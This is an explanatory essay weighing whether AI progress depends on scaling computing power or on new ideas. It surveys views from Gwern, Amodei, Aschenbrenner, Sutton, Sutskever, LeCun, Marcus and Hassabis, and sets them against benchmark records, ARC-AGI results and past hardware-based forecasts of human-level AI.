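Loss is an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results to see whether the losses of small models could predict the task performance of larger ones. Performance closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Other researchers have found tasks on which performance jumps suddenly, gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it gets better.

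There is better evidence for the weaker claim that loss is a useful measure of overall progress. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. However, developers can't tell in advance from this finding which abilities a given loss will bring. A model's abilities can also change after it has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions can greatly improve its performance on tasks without any change in the computing used for that first stage.

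The claim that a large budget could reach the singularity is therefore missing a step. A buyer can estimate what loss a model will reach with a billion dollars of computing, but no formula gives the loss at which a model can do a scientist's job.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern Branwen tried to fill that gap in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which discusses GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and used much the same design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to start running out by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

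He hypothesizes that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If so, larger networks trained on more data would develop abilities that researchers had expected to require complicated designs.

Gwern suggested that a large network contains a huge number of possible smaller programs, and that training favours the ones that predict the data best. A program that memorizes a few sums is simpler than one that can add, so it does well at first. As the network sees more sums, memorizing them all takes too much room, and eventually the simplest program that predicts them is one that does addition. He thought that learning from examples might arise in the same way, once the data contained enough different tasks. He presented this as a guess and said the reasons scale helps were heavily debated.

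The explanation helps answer McCarthy's barometer puzzle, because varied data might force a network to learn something more general than a list of methods. But it does not show that every human ability would appear at some scale, or that the necessary data exist.

Gwern also thought scaling was cheap, citing an estimate that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train. He mocked researchers who would balk at spending "10 milli-Manhattan-Projects", a hundredth of the wartime programme's cost, on a model 100 times as large. In his joke, McCarthy had asked for thirty times that much, along with the Einsteins. Gwern believed that Moravec's forecasts were holding up, but he doubted that many organizations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. He was wrong about the organizations, several of which built models similar in size to GPT-3 within two years.

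### Amodei's big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had reached a similar view at OpenAI. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled an internal document that he dated to 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had argued that clever new techniques mattered very little compared with about seven things:

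1. The amount of computing.
2. The amount of data.
3. The quality and breadth of the data.
4. The length of training.
5. A goal for the training that can keep driving improvement as the system grows, such as predicting text or earning a reward.
6. Two further conditions, as far as he could remember, which keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei said he still held this view and had seen little that contradicted it. Training on text had continued to bring gains, and companies now added a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and programming. He said performance followed the same pattern in this stage: each time the training time was multiplied by a given factor, the score rose by roughly the same amount. Patel had pointed out that no public scaling law existed for this kind of training. Amodei replied that other companies had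 published similar results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's results, and the company benefits if investors believe them.

He expected reinforcement learning to repeat the history of language models. By his account, the first GPT learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to handle tasks it had never seen. Reinforcement learning on enough kinds of task might likewise produce general skill. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years companies would have what he called "a country of geniuses in a data center". His main doubt, apart from wars and similar disruptions, was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

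### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, followed the argument through to what it would cost. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing used for the largest models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms added about as much again by letting developers get the same performance from less computing. He counted separately a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling" and which includes letting a model reason step by step or use other software.

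Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student. If the trends held, he expected a comparable jump by 2027, and he thought it plausible that the resulting models could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run huge numbers of them to speed up AI research, which would start an intelligence explosion. He projected that by 2030 the largest training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and use about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production.

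This is the budget claim of the 1990s with all three links in place. Aschenbrenner's sum is ten times Good's hundred billion dollars, before adjusting for inflation, but he expected commercial revenue and competition between countries to raise the money. The school comparison is the weakest part of his argument. He assumes that another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce a researcher. This has the same problem as arguments based on loss, because nobody has shown how much computing each step up in ability requires.

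*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a more cautious calculation. It estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Investment cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for long, since ten more years of it would multiply spending almost 10,000 times. The report also leaves open how much the extra compute would achieve. Abilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each equal step in ability might require another tenfold increase, in which case exponential growth in spending would produce only steady progress.

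### The record to late 2026

Three measures show how far AI systems have improved while companies have been scaling them. The first is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the research group where Besiroglu and colleagues worked. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the problems changed, but corrections alone cannot explain such a large rise.

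METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, records how long various tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019.

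By spring 2026 METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. It had also corrected its method in March, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace somebody for two working days, because a model that succeeds half the time is much less useful than a reliable employee.

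The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale, so researchers can still compare models after older tests become too easy. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent rate at 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the rate before April 2024. The best score has risen fairly steadily while effective compute has multiplied. This fits the less explosive of Genewein and colleagues' two possibilities, but a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, so the index can't show which possibility is correct.

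All three measures are evidence against the prediction that scaling would stall at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4. They are weaker evidence that computing power caused the improvement, because companies also changed their algorithms, their data and how models use computing power when they answer.

### What scaling takes for granted

Scaling's defenders accept that more computing helps only a method that can use it. Sutton named two that seemed to improve without limit as computing grew, search and learning. He wanted researchers to build in methods for making discoveries instead of their own discoveries about the world. But people have to invent those methods, and the vision networks he praised contain a few human ideas about how images work. Someone also has to find a training goal that keeps working at scale, which is Amodei's fifth condition.

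Hoffmann and colleagues showed how much computing one insight can save. They changed the balance between model size and training text, and hardly anything else. According to the formula with the newer constants, Gopher should have a loss of about 2.00, which a model with Chinchilla's balance could reach with less than half the computing. The researchers also urged others to find training methods with larger exponents, which a larger budget alone cannot produce. If both exponents were 0.5, ten times the computing would remove 44% of the avoidable loss, compared with about a third now.

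Amodei also conceded that language models, unlike people, train on trillions of tokens, far more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. He called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it would not matter. He placed training somewhere between evolution and individual learning, because models start from random numbers while people inherit a brain shaped by evolution. Patel asked why companies were building so many practice environments to teach models particular software if models could already learn quickly from what they read while working. Amodei answered that the aim was general skill, as it had been with text. Sutton, whose essay many supporters of scaling cite, doubts that language models are the right thing to scale.

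## The case that new ideas are still needed

Sutton still believes in the bitter lesson, but he thinks it may count against language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but also depend on human knowledge, and improve as people supply more of it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because such systems can keep producing data after the internet's text has been used up.

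Most people on the insight side now accept that scaling has worked well so far. They argue that something specific is missing, though they disagree about what it is.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton thinks language models lack a goal. He likes McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he says predicting the next token does not count as a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen next. A surprising reply does not change the model's network, so the model never learns what its own words lead to.

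Sutton wants an agent that acts, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour throughout its life. Rewards may come late, so the agent learns to predict its eventual reward at every step. When a chess program takes a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and that increase rewards the move long before the game ends. He also argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee has to learn one company's habits and one client's tastes, which no training set contains.

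Patel asked why companies could not start with a language model and then train it through experience. Sutton conceded that nothing rules this out, but said that in practice researchers had always become attached to human knowledge and lost to people who did without it. AlphaGo is a partial counterexample, since it started from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, though its successor AlphaZero later did better without them.

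Patel also noted that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. In November 2026, Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. On Sutton's view, even that proof would not prove him wrong. A language model that kept learning in a job for months, without a separate retraining stage or the loss of its old skills, would be strong evidence against him.

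### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever, who had asked Musk for thousands of GPUs in 2017, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that research was now coming back, "just with big computers". He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. He thought companies had liked scaling because it was a safe investment. They knew that more data and computing would give a better model, while researchers told to come up with something new might come up with nothing.

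Sutskever thinks the main thing missing is the ability to generalize, or apply what one has learned to new situations. He described a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it apologizes and brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Most people would expect a student who does well after only 100 hours to have the better career. Sutskever suspected that companies made the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the published tests.

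A year later, Zvi made a similar complaint in *AI #197* about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he found intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. This is one user's opinion, but it shows that the complaint was still being made about newer models than the ones Sutskever was describing.

Sutskever accepts that people learn vision and movement quickly because evolution prepared them, since our ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them from little data. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could use too. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because evolution might have supplied more general abilities that mathematics reuses. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computing than we think, as Hughes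 suggested to Moravec in 1998. In that case, a shortage of computing would explain part of the gap between people and machines.

Sutskever does not think that finding the principle requires the largest computers. By his account, researchers built AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, on two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel replied that people had accepted the transformer only after it kept working at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. It had raised $3 billion, and its rivals spent much of their money serving customers. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion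 to $6 billion a year on experiments.

So an idea that is cheap to try may still be expensive to recognize as a good one, which gives a large budget a role even in an age of research. SSI seems to have felt the need for more computing, since in July 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia that would increase its computing about tenfold.

In the interview, Sutskever said that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This makes his view harder to test, because rising benchmark scores no longer count against it. His view would be wrong if a model built by current methods could learn an unfamiliar job with about as much practice and guidance as a person needs. He expected a machine that learns this well to be 5 to 20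 years away.

Sutskever's own company, SSI, might provide a new idea. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* passed on reports that SSI's first model would update its parameters as it read a document. Current models hold what they read only temporarily. An investor expected the launch within days, but Sutskever had not commented.

### LeCun and the physical world

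Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, goes further than Sutskever. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world.

In his talks, LeCun supports this with a calculation about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text is too limited a source of knowledge about the world. But blind children also learn to reason, so most of those bytes can't be essential, and the calculation doesn't show which ones are. He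 answers that video is repetitive, and that this repetition lets a machine find its structure.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model" that learns mainly from video. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on details such as the movement of leaves, so his design predicts an abstract description of what comes next. A robot could then predict the results of several actions and choose the best. LeCun has often compared machines with teenagers, who learn to drive within hours. If a robot controlled by a language model learned to drive that quickly, it would refute his view.

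One of his simpler predictions has already proved wrong. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This doesn't refute his broader claim, because describing a push is easier than controlling a robot arm, but it shows that people can easily underestimate what text contains. His broader claim is also becoming harder to test, because companies now train their models on images and video too.

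### Marcus and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those in a computer program or an algebraic formula. He argues that without them, a system learns rough patterns and makes unpredictable mistakes.

He emphasized *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple gave language models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Models that reason step by step did well with a few discs but failed almost completely by ten, even when the researchers gave them the method.

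The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never notices its mistakes would solve it only 36% of the time. Long tasks therefore require either extreme reliability or a way of catching errors. Critics replied that the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle perfectly. Marcus took this as support for his view, since a program is a set of explicit rules. He has a point, but language models can already write and run programs, which makes the explicit rules he says are missing much easier to obtain.

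Marcus has been unusually clear about what would prove him wrong. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include understanding a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a biography without invented facts, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last of these looks within reach, since many of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs in this form, but AI would still have to do seven of the others. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

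### Hassabis and the middle position

In late 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as well as scaling. He still said that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He said his company divided its effort about equally between scaling and innovation.

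He wants systems that keep learning, plan over long periods and perform consistently, unlike current ones, which can win mathematics medals but still make elementary mistakes. In early 2026 he proposed testing originality by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Success would be impressive, but failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked some principle.

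Hassabis allows that scaling might be enough, so almost no single result would refute him. His guess about the number of breakthroughs is easier to test, because it would look wrong if machines learned to remember and plan but still could not do a scientist's work.

### What researchers in general believe

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

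The result shows that doubts about scaling were common, not limited to a few famous critics. But the respondents volunteered, and about two-thirds worked in universities, which cannot afford the largest models. The wording also leaves unclear what counts as a "current approach", so a respondent who thought one modest improvement was needed could give the same answer as one who thought neural networks were a dead end.

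No later survey appears to have repeated the question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) instead asked when AGI would arrive. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. People could give that date because they expect missing ideas to take decades or because they expect scaling to be slow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. More information of the same kind may therefore not settle their disagreement.

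### A test built to resist scale

An ordinary benchmark is a poor way to find out whether scaling has a limit. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. He found that beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in computing would add only a percentage point or two. But scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, and an S-shaped curve flattens by definition. Shukla also treated 90% on this test as a stand-in for AGI. By his figures, reaching 90% takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, an amount he believed a current model had already used.

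François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test to avoid this kind of problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. With enough training data, a system can score highly on a familiar task without being intelligent in this sense. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, therefore uses unfamiliar puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

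The winner of a 2020 contest used brute force, writing a program that tried many combinations of simple grid operations. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to defeat such searches. Its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. An AI system's score on a level is the square of the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the system needs, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a human gets 1%. This helps explain the tiny scores at launch.

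| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best models at launch | Under 5% |
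| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with features designed by OpenAI |

Each new ARC-AGI test has stayed hard for language models for less time than the last: about five years for ARC-AGI-1, less than one for ARC-AGI-2, and about six months for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, it had not arrived in March 2026.

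### What raised the scores

Making models larger without changing how they were trained did not solve ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was much bigger than GPT-4o and scored about 10%. The preview of o3 had scored 75.7% two months earlier. o3's main advantage was reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length before answering, although OpenAI had also trained it on most of the public practice puzzles. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that more computing alone would not have got GPT-4 to that score.

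Computing power still mattered once the method existed. Giving o3 172 times as much of it on the puzzles cut its error rate by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but this was very expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro later did much better for $0.52 a puzzle.

Companies may also have trained their models on this type of puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, noticed that a Gemini 3 model referred to the colours by the test's standard code numbers, although its instructions didn't explain the code. The model had probably not seen the hidden puzzles before, but their format was familiar, which makes them a weaker test of its ability to learn something new.

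A harness is the software around a model that shows it the problem, stores its notes and passes on its answers. A company called Poetiq wrote one that had Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and try again, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. Some harnesses depend heavily on what people know about a task. When ARC Prize launched its third test, it reported that one harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

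The largest dispute is over GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to a model during a long task. OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

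The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is fair for the last 37 points. But less than six months earlier, the best models had scored about 0.5%, and the rise from there to 62.7% did not depend on OpenAI's features. The companies have not disclosed enough to show how much of that rise came from larger models, better training or practice on similar games.

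Several critics list memory among the things that language models lack. If a harness that manages notes better can raise a model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, at least part of that problem needed only good engineering. Keeping notes is still different from the continual learning that Sutton wants, because the network does not change.

### Whether reinforcement learning was the new idea

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length. Such a model attempts a problem, sometimes in thousands of steps, and a checker grades the final answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

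Supporters of the insight-driven approach can fairly claim this training method as a new idea. It brought large gains on ARC-AGI-1, where enlarging the old recipe had brought modest ones. Sutskever adds that o1 did not need an especially large amount of computing. Scaling's defenders can answer that the method's ingredients were old, since Sutton and others had developed reinforcement learning decades earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method within four months. Companies then scaled it up, and Sutskever had heard that they were using more computing for it than for learning from text.

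Both claims can be true. The episode weakens the view that a large budget is enough without new ideas, but also the view that the missing ideas are too deep for money to speed their discovery. A well-funded laboratory found this idea within a few years of GPT-3, while it was scaling. We cannot tell from one success how many more ideas are needed, which is what Hanson asked Yudkowsky in 2008.

Some missing ideas may just save computing. Sutskever wants models to use a value function, an estimate of how well things are going, like the one a chess program uses when it takes a piece. A model could then learn that a line of reasoning was unpromising as soon as it gave up on it, instead of waiting for the final grade. But he said anything a model can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. A large enough budget could therefore replace that idea. He does not think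 a large budget could replace better generalization. He made that claim more than a year after o1 appeared, so the success of reinforcement learning is not a rebuttal to it.

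## What the forecasts and the funded programmes delivered

Several of the people who thought computing power determined the pace of AI progress predicted when the required hardware would exist, so we can compare their dates with the machines engineers built. Their forecasts of machine intelligence are harder to assess because some of the predicted dates have not arrived. For each supercomputer, the table gives the year it reached the required speed on the standard test for ranking such machines.

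| Forecast | Hardware predicted (operations a second) | When it arrived | AI predicted | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> for $10 million before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million | Human equivalence around 2028 | 2004: the best driverless vehicle in a 142-mile desert race covered 7 miles |
| Vinge, 1993 | No figure of his own | | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, and the event itself between 2005 and 2030 | 2023: GPT-4 passed many professional exams but invented facts |
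| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> in the largest supercomputers by about 2008 and in home computers before 2030 | 2005 in a supercomputer, 2025 in a $2,000 graphics card | Lizard-like robots around 2010, humanlike ones around 2040 | 2010: a research robot took more than 20 minutes to fold a towel |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 by about 2020 | 2013 in a supercomputer, not yet for $1,000 | A machine that passes the Turing test by 2029 | 2020: GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often lost the thread |
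| Yudkowsky, 1999 | No figure | | Self-improving AI by 2010 under his plan, or about 2020 without it | 2020: GPT-3 could write short pieces of code |

The supercomputer forecasts were very good. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005, three years early, and by 2008 another IBM machine, Roadrunner, was ten times as fast. The fastest supercomputers also reached Bostrom's low estimate in 2005 and his high one, 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, in 2018, both within the periods he had predicted. Moravec's older forecast of a $10 million machine also came true early. Moravec (2004) reported in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations a second.

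Cheap hardware took longer. Moravec thought in 1998 that computers were doubling in performance every year, but at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1.5 times a year for the same money, doubling takes about 1.7 years. His prediction of brain-equivalent hardware in the home during the 2020s still came true, because he had left himself plenty of time. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 200 times higher, and he was wrong about the price. (Cheaper graphics cards passed Moravec's figure several years before 2025 if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. On the same generous count, the best home cards of 2025 still fell several times short of Kurzweil's.)

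Human-level AI did not follow at once. No household robot had the general abilities of a lizard in 2010 or of a mouse in 2020. Moravec's final date, 2040, is still some way off. He told *Wired* in 1995 that robots could be as smart as people by then, according to Elon University's archive of old predictions.

Kurzweil's prediction of when a machine will pass the Turing test is also still unresolved. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. But Kurzweil has bet on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews.

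Moravec had a better picture of the order in which machines would match human abilities. He imagined those abilities as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improve, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics while robots struggle with laundry, which fits this order well, but language models that hold a conversation do not fit it. His schedule for robots matches events even less well, because he expected them to move around competently long before they could reason like people.

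The forecasts in the table are not independent, and forecasters who agreed were often repeating one argument. Muehlhauser found that 18 of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI came from a group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and talked to one another regularly. The collection had only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power towards an estimate of the brain's.

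The insight camp is harder to test because its members rarely gave useful dates. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years is too wide to be a useful test. The closest thing to a field-wide forecast is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes. In it, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group has been the most accurate so far, but the survey did not record whether they thought progress depended on better ideas or faster computers.

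### Why human-level AI did not follow the hardware

Moravec had doubted beforehand that anyone would use such expensive machines for AI. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He was right about Roadrunner, which Los Alamos National Laboratory used mainly for nuclear weapons calculations. The lack of human-level AI in 2008 is therefore weak evidence against him.

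Moravec was wrong about the economics, though his own paper contains the reason. He pointed out that an animal has to learn for itself, whereas a robot can copy what another robot has learned. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, learning from large collections of examples and passing the results to every robot sold. AI companies now do roughly this, and they can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model because millions of customers share the cost.

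This also suggests that a machine able to run a humanlike mind may be far too weak to train one. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as Moravec's estimate for the brain would perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2018, about when language models began their rapid improvement. The timing may be a coincidence, since Moravec offered the factor of 1,000 only as a "maybe".

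By Moravec's estimate, a person's brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in its first twenty years (about 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds). GPT-3's training took about five times as many and did not produce anything close to an adult's abilities. Perhaps the estimate is too low, or people inherit much of what they would otherwise have to learn, or they learn by a better method, as Sutskever thinks.

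The case for missing ideas is stronger because the machines of 2008 could probably have trained neural networks that appeared years later. Roadrunner could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, needed about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which Roadrunner could have done in under ten minutes at full speed. GPT-2, released in 2019, needed roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which would have taken a little over three weeks. Training would have taken longer in practice, because real programs never reach full speed and nobody in 2008 knew how to make so many processors work together on one network, but a few months would probably have been enough.

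The computing power for AlexNet and GPT-2 existed years before anyone used it, but researchers lacked the methods, the data and a reason to try. Training GPT-3, by contrast, would have occupied Roadrunner for about ten years, so even a researcher with the complete design would have had to wait for a faster machine.

### Yudkowsky's case against brain comparisons

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that nobody can use comparisons between computers and brains to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote much of the essay as an imagined conversation with Moravec.

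The date, he said, depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. We can write these as *H*(*t*), *K*(*t*) and *R*(*K*), where *t* is time. Human-level AI becomes possible when

*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Moravec had a good graph of *H*, but nobody has a graph of *K* or knows the function *R*. The brain shows only what one design needs, and natural selection produced that design by methods very unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky compared this to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. People see the absurdity because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought they would see the same problem with computation if they knew how either a brain or a future AI uses it.

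Yudkowsky's target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain, how many examples it would need and what the training would cost. She combined this with other estimates, including one of all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarized the result as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky noted that 2050 was thirty years away, and that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI at that distance. The writer Charles Platt had jokingly stated this pattern as a law, and Vinge had mentioned it in 1993.

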